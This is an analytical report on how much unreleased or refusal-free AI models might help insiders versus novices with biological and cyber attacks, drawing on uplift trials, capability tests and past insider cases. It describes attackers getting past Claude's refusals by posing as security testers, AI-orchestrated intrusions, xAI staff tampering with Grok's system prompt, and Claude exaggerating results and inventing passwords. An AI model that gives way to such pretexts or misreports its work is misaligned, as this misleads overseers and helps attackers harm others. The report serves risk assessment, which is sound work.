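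The study's other observations suggest how expertise might matter. The biologists asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than the students did. On two of the five stages, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of biologists working without it, so it substituted there for some of the expertise they lacked.

OpenAI's precautions are relevant to the trusted-insider argument because the company evidently did not think that vetting and a doctorate were enough. It required every participant to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The biologists, some of whom had the version without refusals, also had to work at a secure site under observation, without their phones.

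A later trial, in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, to GPT-4o or to a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. This was a better design because experts and novices used the same versions, which made it possible to separate the effect of skill from the effect of access. But the card shows the pass rates only in a chart and doesn't discuss which group gained more. OpenAI rated the model's biological risk as low, even before safeguards.

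GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now far behind the leading models, so these results can't show how much an expert would gain today. OpenAI's trials are now useful mainly for their design.

### Experts with recent Claude models

Much of the later evidence about experts comes from Anthropic. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven developers, with running such a trial. The comparison seems to have covered only recent models, since it listed no trials for OpenAI despite its earlier work. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had Claude without safeguards, and the other had only basic internet resources.

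Groups of that size can reveal only very large effects on whether people succeed. If nobody in a control group of ten succeeds, at least four of ten people using the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant on a standard one-sided test. Smaller effects can show up in scores on a scale, like those that almost doubled with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's protocol trials.

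The trial closest to an insider's situation is Anthropic's April 2026 virology protocol trial with the helpful-only Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary of the model's system card gives some of the results. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

That is about a third fewer critical errors than with the earlier model, but the true improvement may be smaller or larger. The same summary lists 5.6 errors for Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6 and should have done worse. Differences between participants or trials may therefore account for about one error, perhaps more.

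A fall in errors also doesn't translate simply into a higher chance of success. If one critical error ruins a protocol, and errors occur independently and at random, a person who averages 6.6 critical errors would produce a protocol with none about 0.14 per cent of the time, and a person who averages 4.3 would do so about 1.4 per cent of the time. The second person's chance of success would be ten times as high but only about 1.2 percentage points higher. Real errors probably cluster, so this is only an illustration.

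According to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the outside summary, the experts in Anthropic's trials were biologists with doctoral-level training but no expertise in weapons. In a separate trial, they planned a biological catastrophe, and none produced a plan that graders judged both greatly improved by the model and credible in practice.

Anthropic also asked specialists to probe the model and rate how much it could help. According to the summary's page on *Claude Mythos Preview*, the median rating was 2 out of 4 ("force multiplier"), nobody gave the highest rating, and the model gave specific, usable information that saved experts time. This fits the expectation, which Chan and colleagues share, that specialists gain mainly speed and breadth.

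The model tended to prefer complicated designs to practical ones and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones, at least at the level needed to replace an expert. If that assessment is right, a biologist could use the model for breadth and provide the judgement it lacked, while a novice would have no good way of choosing between its suggestions. This is a plausible reason for experts to gain more, but it is inferred from the model's weaknesses, and no trial measured the difference between the two kinds of user.

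In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about a newer model, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Well-resourced actors are probably groups with money, specialists and a laboratory, so the claim doesn't directly cover a lone employee. It is more relevant to an employee who can give such a group access to the version without safeguards. The claim also implies that Anthropic thinks a model can significantly help people who are already capable, but this is the company's judgement and comes without an estimate of the gain.

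Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore concentrates on whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique from September 2026. The critique calls on Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants and carry out independent risk assessments with third parties.

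Anthropic is more cautious about help for novices than the novice trials alone would require. But none of those trials tested a Claude model from 2026, so they don't show that the caution is unnecessary. The Mythos Preview results also may not reflect the help that staff can get now, because several newer versions have followed it, including the one described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

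Instead of running trials with people, companies often use quicker tests of the model alone. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virologists wrote and reviewed. It covers practical problems that could matter for misuse but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialisms scored 22.1 per cent.

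The experts scored low partly because of how the test is marked. In the version that Reflection AI used, each question offers four to ten statements, and a person or model gets the mark only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If mistakes were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time would get full marks on only about 21 per cent of questions with seven statements, and someone who did so 90 per cent of the time would get full marks on about 48 per cent. A model can therefore score twice as high as a virologist by being only about ten percentage points more accurate on each statement.

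Scores have risen since then, as the table shows. The rows with images and the text-only rows use different question sets, so small differences between them mean little.

| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialisms | Text and images | 22.1% |
| Best model in the original comparison | Text and images | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text and images | 48.3% |
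| Claude Mythos Preview | Text and images | 57.4% |
| Experts | Text only, 2026 version | 21.1% |
| Beam | Text only, 2026 version | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | Text only, 2026 version | 56.4% |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, but the open-weight model GLM-5.2 now scores about as well on a similar set of questions (last row). On this kind of knowledge, an insider with Mythos Preview would have little advantage over someone who downloaded GLM-5.2.

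A helpful-only version may not give the insider much advantage. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on high-risk biological requests that they should refuse, and ten of the models refused no more than about 36 per cent of the requests.

However, the test measures only whether a model can choose the right answers to written questions. It doesn't cover getting materials, keeping a long experiment going or noticing that something has gone wrong. Tests meant to measure tacit knowledge have the same limits. GPT-4o scored 69 per cent on OpenAI's questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, but written questions can test only the part of tacit knowledge that people can put into words.

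Hong and colleagues chose models that performed well on biology tests, but novices who used them were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. An expert's gain could be closer to what the test scores suggest, because an expert can do more with a correct answer.

### Novices and experts on the same task

No published trial seems to have compared novices and experts on the same biology task with the same recent model. In its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI gave both groups the same tasks but different versions of the model. In its GPT-4o trial, it gave both groups the same versions, but the model is from 2024 and the system card provides little detail. More recent trials have tested either novices or experts.

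The recent results aren't directly comparable. Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory tasks, the Amazon study used specialists' scores and estimates of success, and Anthropic counted errors in written protocols. The models, time limits and sources available to the control groups also differed. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. For example, Anthropic found a large gain in written protocols and Hong and colleagues found almost none in the laboratory, but this doesn't show that experts gain more than novices, because the difference could come entirely from the tasks.

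There also seems to be no controlled trial of experts using models at a laboratory bench. The nearest evidence is from junior researchers, who fall between novice and expert. Chan and colleagues describe such researchers carrying out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of CRISPR-GPT, a system built from several AI agents, but mention no comparison group that worked without it. A controlled trial of experts would test the case in which a model could plausibly help most, because the participants could already do the physical work.

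A developer could come close to answering the question by repeating OpenAI's GPT-4o trial design with the best public model and an unreleased helpful-only model. The difference between the results with each model would show how much inside access adds for novices and for experts.

OpenAI kept its 2024 study small partly because each repeat exposes more people to information about biological weapons. It also gave participants tasks about unrelated agents and processes, so that nobody could combine the answers into one working method. A trial of a whole attack would not have that protection, and its expert participants would be the people best able to use what they learned.

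## Evidence from hacking, software and office work

Hacking is closer than laboratory biology to what most technical staff at AI companies know. It is also easier to study, because researchers can build a practice network and let people or models attack it without hurting anyone. Researchers have given the same models to people at two levels of skill and measured how much each group improved, which nobody seems to have done for biology with recent models.

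### Trials at two levels of skill

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. RAND ran it for AISI to study how AI affects attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains on practice systems. Half could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI.

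AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the gains were not statistically significant. If the two skill groups were about the same size, each combination of skill and AI access had only about 40 people, so the 13-point difference between the groups' gains could easily be due to chance.

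The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seem to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. The results all weakly suggest that novices gained more.

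Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up at least three times. With a helpful-only model, they would have avoided these refusals and follow-ups.

A smaller experiment found a clearer difference. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), is about reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find weaknesses in commercial software, and defenders use it to study malicious programs. The researchers asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two programs each, with a language model's help on one chosen at random. The model raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98 per cent, which brought them level with the experts, who gained little from it.

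These novices had already used language models for reverse engineering. Basque and colleagues recruited participants mostly through personal and professional contacts and relied on them to report their own expertise.

The model helped most with standard algorithms, which participants sorted through up to 2.4 times as fast with it. Its answers got worse on large or unfamiliar code. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a short summary of the study, calls vulnerability detection the worst use of the models, because false alarms damaged trust and performance. Some experts did worse as a result. The novices caught up in understanding programs, but not necessarily in finding the real weaknesses an attacker needs.

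In a competition run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises, the measure used determines whether AI appears to have helped stronger or weaker teams more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 1,078 teams spent three days on 36 challenges, and that 120 of the teams used AI agents. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the teams with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as the others' overall, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5 per cent, so by that measure AI helped the weaker teams more.

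AI sped up the strongest teams more than weaker ones. Hack The Box reported that elite teams using AI under human supervision finished challenges three to four times as fast. Some weaker teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower, because their agents got stuck in loops without proper oversight. Solve rates may greatly understate what a strong team gains, because a team that already solves most challenges can't triple its score but can still cut its time.

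Hack The Box doesn't seem to have assigned AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways too. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

### Agents that need little direction

RAND's participants used the models as chatbots, which could advise them but could not carry out the attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team tried the same challenges with Claude Code, which lets a model run commands itself. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

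No novices took part in the follow-up, and the researchers who wrote the prompts knew that the challenges had solutions. But people in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and eight months later a publicly available agent needed hardly any help. On tasks like these, most of the difference between a novice and a technical user has probably disappeared.

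AISI has tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which is closer to a real intrusion. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

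A success rate of three in ten is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and really has a 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance that at least one will work. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert its defenders. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it.

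AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI notes that big jumps in ability do not always require a new model release. A developer's staff presumably get such intermediate versions first, so an insider's advantage can grow between releases.

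*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the published account that comes closest to the case of an untrained insider. In it, Anthropic reports that engineers with "no formal security training" asked the model to spend the night looking for vulnerabilities that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. The next morning they had a complete, working exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a vulnerability.

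This is an anecdote, with no figures for how many engineers tried or how often the model failed. The engineers knew how to run software and could probably tell whether an exploit worked, so the result doesn't extend to an executive or a finance employee. But it suggests that a software engineer at an AI company no longer needs much security training to attack computer systems.

Mythos Preview also did much better than Opus 4.6, a public model. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn weaknesses it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

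Finding new weaknesses can still take a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. An employee could search this way at the company's expense if nobody noticed the usage.

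### Attackers with and without skill

Anthropic (2025) described a UK-based criminal "with only basic coding skills" who used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The criminal offered it on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thinks this person could not have built the encryption, or the parts that hide the program from security software, without the model.

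The model evidently supplied much of the seller's skill. But it may help an unskilled attacker less than this suggests, because such an attacker could already buy ransomware from someone else, as this seller's customers could. Anthropic also had to infer the seller's abilities from the seller's activity and requests, and people often ask a model to do things they could do themselves.

The same Anthropic report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. North Korea previously spent years training such workers. Anthropic found that people who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English were now passing technical interviews and delivering work that satisfied their employers. The trusted-insider argument depends on staff being experts and on their employer knowing who they are, and these workers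 met neither condition.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved much more capable people. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group built a system around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

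The operators chose the targets, decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and approved what to steal. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be security company staff running legitimate tests. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so they had to check what it reported.

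Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the share of the work done by AI, not how much more the operators achieved than they would have without it. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That would be a large gain for skilled attackers even if AI didn't make any single attack more likely to succeed. An insider with similar skills could use a helpful-only model without inventing a cover story, and one whose job is testing security would have a genuine reason to use it.

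Anthropic's view of who benefits has since shifted towards the unskilled. A heading in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report, published in September, covers cases from the previous eight months. In one, a single French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to break into the systems of European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. In another, a group that included two undergraduates in China set up AI agents to search security products for unknown weaknesses, and the agents found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

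Skilled groups benefited too. A Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rebuild it until it went undetected again. Anthropic adds that publicly available tools now provide much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself in 2025.

These are the cases that Anthropic found most notable, and it can see only misuse of its own models. Its investigators are unlikely to write about the many beginners who presumably tried and failed. None of the hacking in the September report used Fable or Mythos models, so it shows what attackers can do with weaker models than an insider would have. At least one criminal, a Russian speaker, wanted something stronger and tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, all of which failed.

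*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), uses a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account has a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The researchers removed technical skill from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill would therefore account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the remaining score.

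Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they "orchestrate" the model, not in technical skill. Orchestrating means connecting the model to tools and letting it work through the stages of an attack. Their score is only a rough guide to uplift, because it also counts intent and harm. Claude itself graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the best attackers may have escaped detection. Still, orchestration is largely elicitation skill, which many engineers at AI companies have.

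### Programmers, support staff and entrepreneurs

Basque and colleagues compare their result for experts with a trial of experienced programmers by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' work on large, established software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

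In METR's trial, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than half of the model's suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting the rest. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. The trial did not include novices, so it can't show that beginners would have gained more, but it does show that experts can misjudge whether a model is helping them.

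METR's 2026 follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, suggests that the slowdown did not last. Returning developers from the first trial were an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits were an estimated 4 per cent faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the data likely leave out some of the largest gains. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted it.

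Office work provides the best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps in skill. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during conversations. The company introduced it gradually, which let the researchers compare agents with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while experienced and highly skilled agents hardly changed. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

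A trial in Kenya found the reverse. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 business adviser they could message on WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on business performance. Businesses that had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, and those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

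### What decides who gains more

The support assistant and the business adviser both gave written advice, but the adviser left more to the user's judgement. Support agents responded to problems that customers had described, and could often send the suggested reply unchanged. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it gave beginners knowledge that those agents already had. The Kenyan owners had to choose which problems to raise and then decide whether the advice suited their business. Stronger and weaker owners both asked for advice, but Otis and colleagues' analysis of the messages suggests that the weaker owners asked about harder problems.

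Tasks also differ in whether the user can tell when the model is wrong. In the challenges RAND used, a successful attacker finds a hidden piece of text, which proves that the attack worked. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm that they are real. With such checks, an engineer without security training can discard the model's failures and keep its successes. Basque and colleagues' participants had no such check on the weaknesses the model reported, and its false alarms misled even some of the experts. The Chinese group had to find out for itself which passwords worked.

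The developers in METR's study also knew things that the model didn't, such as why their projects worked as they did. An insider who attacks their own employer has the same kind of advantage, and a model could make them faster without being able to replace them. An insider who attacks another organisation has no special knowledge of the target and depends more on the model's abilities.

Much of the skill needed to attack poorly defended outside targets therefore now seems to come from the model. An ordinary software engineer with an unreleased model, no refusals and a large computing budget might do nearly as well as a security specialist with the same access. This is partly an inference, because no trial has compared the two using a recent agent.

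Skill may matter more when people are actively defending a network. An intruder then has to judge which actions will attract attention and when to stop, and a wrong guess can end the attack. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and AISI is developing such tests. The challenges in RAND's trial had no defenders, so the trial can't show how much of an expert's advantage comes from avoiding detection.

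The dividing line also moves quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. As in the five-step attack plan, specialists keep their advantage only while the user still has to do hard steps. The first model that can do all the hard steps is likely to be unreleased, and while it stays internal, its developer's engineers could carry out attacks that untrained outsiders could not.

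## What past insiders did with their expertise

There seems to be no public case of an AI company employee using an unreleased model to attack anyone. But insiders at laboratories, banks and technology companies have caused serious harm without such models, and their cases give some idea of how much more harm expertise makes possible than access alone.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known biological attack that investigators blamed on a trusted expert. In September and October, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others became ill. After seven years, the FBI and US postal inspectors concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, had sent the letters and acted alone.

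The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains how investigators reached this conclusion. They considered more than 1,000 people, partly based on scientific ability and access to the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters. In 2007, genetic tests traced the spores to a single flask that Ivins had created and maintained, which left very few suspects. Investigators checked the alibis, notebooks and emails of people with access to the laboratory where the flask was kept, and assessed whether each had the skill to produce such pure, concentrated spores. They ruled out everyone except Ivins. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court has tested the evidence.

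In 2011, a US National Academies committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The finding didn't clear Ivins, because investigators also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. But he was never convicted, so calling the case an insider attack relies on the FBI's judgement.

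Investigators had earlier suspected the wrong person because of his expertise. Steven Hatfill had worked at the same institute in the late 1990s, with almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain, and he seemed to know how someone could spread anthrax by post. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in 2002. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's flask.

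If the FBI was right about Ivins, he combined field knowledge and practical skill with authorized access to a flask of dangerous bacteria, which few experts have. He would probably have failed if he had lacked either the skill or the flask. An AI company doesn't give its staff anything equivalent to the flask, even if it gives them a helpful-only model.

The Ivins case also weakens the claim that expert colleagues will recognise and report a wrongdoer. He worked among specialists who were as well placed as anyone to notice unusual work with anthrax, yet investigators took about six years to trace the spores to his flask. According to the Department of Justice, he tried to shift the blame to colleagues during the investigation.

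### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had far more people and money than a single researcher but much less success with biological weapons. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from anthrax and from botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce, and several times released the results in and around Tokyo. There are no confirmed illnesses from these releases. The anthrax that members sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 closely matched an animal vaccine strain that rarely causes disease.

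Aum Shinrikyo recruited graduates of good universities, but the man who led its biological work had studied viruses, and its attempt to use anthrax, a bacterium, failed. Its chemists had more success making sarin, a nerve agent that the group used to kill several people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

Money and a general scientific education were therefore not enough for Aum's biological attack to succeed, but skill wasn't the only difference between Aum's attempt and the anthrax letters. Ivins's flask held a dangerous strain, which Aum lacked. Aum's task was also harder, because it was trying to infect a city by spraying, while the letters delivered spores directly to the people who opened them.

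It is hard to say how much a current model would have helped Aum. A knowledgeable adviser might have told its members their strain was harmless, and a model that refuses nothing could now give the same advice. A model would probably have helped less with laboratory problems, judging by the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial. Aum already had money, premises and willing members, so it resembled the expert with one weak step in the five-step example.

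### Crime by employees

Most harm by insiders involves neither weapons nor much skill. The US Secret Service studied such harm with CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002, of which 15 were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. A second report from the project, on computer sabotage (U.S. Secret Service and CERT, 2005), covers 49 incidents from the same years. The table compares the two reports.

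| | Banking and finance | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 49 |
| Insiders in technical jobs | 23% | 86% |
| Incidents with simple methods | 87% | 61% |
| Insiders with authorised access at the time | 78% | 43% |
| Insiders with previous arrests | 27% | 30% |
| Incidents noticed by people outside the security staff | 61% | 71% |

In the finance report, "simple methods" means legitimate commands that an ordinary user could give. In one case, two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports took money to remove bad entries and invent good ones, causing losses of more than $215,000. In the sabotage report, it means the insider used only relatively unsophisticated methods, such as ordinary commands.

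The kind of crime probably explains most of the difference in the share of technical staff. The sabotage report covers only people whose main aim was to damage an organisation or harm a particular person, not to make money. In the finance report, too, technical staff carried out all four acts of sabotage. (Randazzo and colleagues call these the only four insiders in technical jobs, but they also put the share at 23 per cent, or about six of the 26 people involved.) Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006), based on a larger set of 116 cases, describe the typical fraudster as a current employee in a non-technical, non-management job who used only legitimate commands.

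Neither report shows whether technical staff are more likely to offend, because that depends on how many of them the organisations employed. At the financial firms, technical staff made up 23 per cent of the insiders. If they were 10 per cent of all staff, they were about 2.7 times as likely to offend as their colleagues. If they were 30 per cent, they were about 0.7 times as likely.

Even the saboteurs, who mostly had technical skill, often didn't need it for the attack. One, the lead developer of an important program, made sure he had the only copy of its source code. After a demotion, he wiped his work laptop, and the company could not update the program for the several months it took to get the code back from him. His expertise had put him in a position to do this damage, but wiping the laptop took no special skill. In about a quarter of the sabotage cases, the insider had already left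 but could still get in because the employer had not disabled their access.

Other insiders relied on what they knew about their organisations. Some of the saboteurs whose employers had disabled their access still got in because they knew the organisation's procedures and weaknesses. In the finance report, one insider knew that audits were most likely at the end of a month, quarter or year, and avoided those times.

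### The rare, severe cases

Most of the losses were small, but a few were very large. In the sabotage report, 42 per cent of the organisations lost $20,000 or less, and about 2 per cent lost more than $10 million. In the finance report, a former employee's programmed attack deleted 10 billion files and cost about $3 million. A currency trader caused the largest loss in either report, losing an investment bank more than $600 million between 1997 and early 2002 while appearing to be one of its best performers.

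The trader's job was not obviously technical, but he had studied some computer science at college and had written much of the software the bank used to record and audit trades. He designed it to hide his illegal trades and kept changing it as his methods changed. Auditors still became suspicious, but they and the trader had the same supervisor, who told them to stop raising concerns in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

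In this case, the trader's expertise made the harm worse by helping him hide his losses for years and by making his employer reluctant to question him. An AI company that depends on a few researchers could be similarly reluctant to investigate one of them. But one case doesn't prove that skilled insiders generally cause larger losses.

The reports may also understate the role of expertise. Their researchers found cases through news coverage, court records and Secret Service investigations, and they warn that organisations often keep such incidents quiet. Skilled insiders may be harder to catch, so the most capable ones could be missing from the reports. The cases are also more than 20 years old, and companies now log much more of what their staff do.

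The reports give only limited support for vetting and relying on colleagues. A check for previous arrests would have flagged fewer than a third of the insiders in either report. Colleagues or managers considered only 4 per cent of the finance insiders untrustworthy, and one finance insider had an outstanding record over ten years in banking. Saboteurs were more noticeable, as some 80 per cent had already attracted attention through troubling or inappropriate behaviour, such as arguments and absences, and 84 per cent were at least partly seeking revenge. An employer that watches for such behaviour might therefore notice an angry engineer, but probably not a calm one motivated by money or working for a foreign government.

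In 85 per cent of the finance cases, someone else knew at least part of the plan. These were mostly people who were involved or stood to benefit, and co-workers knew in only 22 per cent of the cases. A model that replaced accomplices would remove most of these potential witnesses.

These cases suggest that access is often enough for ordinary harm, such as fraud and deleted files, because the employer's systems carry out the insider's commands. A bank's computer moves money or changes a credit record when an authorised person tells it to. An employee can get dangerous help from a helpful-only model just as easily, but someone still has to act on that help. The insider's own expertise matters more at that stage, unless the model can do the difficult parts.

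### Employees of technology companies

In 2019, US prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of using their access to collect information on critics of the Saudi government. One had managed media partnerships in the Middle East, a job that probably involved no programming. Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) reports that evidence at his trial showed he repeatedly looked up private account details and accepted at least $200,000 from a Saudi official, along with a luxury watch he later valued at $42,000. According to RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*, prosecutors say the other employee obtained data from more than 6,000 accounts. He left the United States in 2015, after managers confronted him.

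Fox59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports that Twitter responded to the charges by saying it limited access to sensitive account information to "a limited group of trained and vetted employees". The company was describing its controls in 2019, several years after the alleged spying, so the statement doesn't show how carefully it had vetted either man. But the convicted manager needed only the tools Twitter had given him.

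Stealing an AI company's secrets may take more skill, because the thief has to know which documents are valuable. The Indian Express reported that a federal jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The conviction was not for misusing a model.

Two incidents at xAI in 2025 did involve a model. In February, users found that the system prompt of its Grok chatbot contained an instruction to ignore accusations of misinformation against Musk or Trump. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt and got round the company's review process.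 It promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Changing a system prompt takes permission, or a way around it, and a few sentences of English, so whoever made the changes needed little expertise. Because the model was already in public use, the changes affected a very large number of people, and users noticed both quickly. If an employee altered the system prompt of an internal model, far fewer people would see its answers. The explanations for the changes come from xAI, which had an interest in presenting the changes as the work of individuals, and outsiders cannot check those explanations.

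### The OpenAI recording case

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, staff found a recorder on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room that the engineer was not authorised to enter. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors later said that his computer held recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September. If so, nobody noticed the recording for weeks.

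Prosecutors allege that he used AI in two ways. The first was to get advice on building and hiding the recorder. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the engineer of writing these requests himself, while National Herald reports that the requests came from a chatbot account associated with his spouse, which shared several identifiers with his. There is no sign in the case that getting this advice required an unreleased model, and an engineer could probably have found it elsewhere.

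The second was to learn about the company. According to a court filing that The Indian Express describes, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, identifies the tool as Codex and adds that he allegedly asked for internal context on one meeting, such as messages on the company's Slack.

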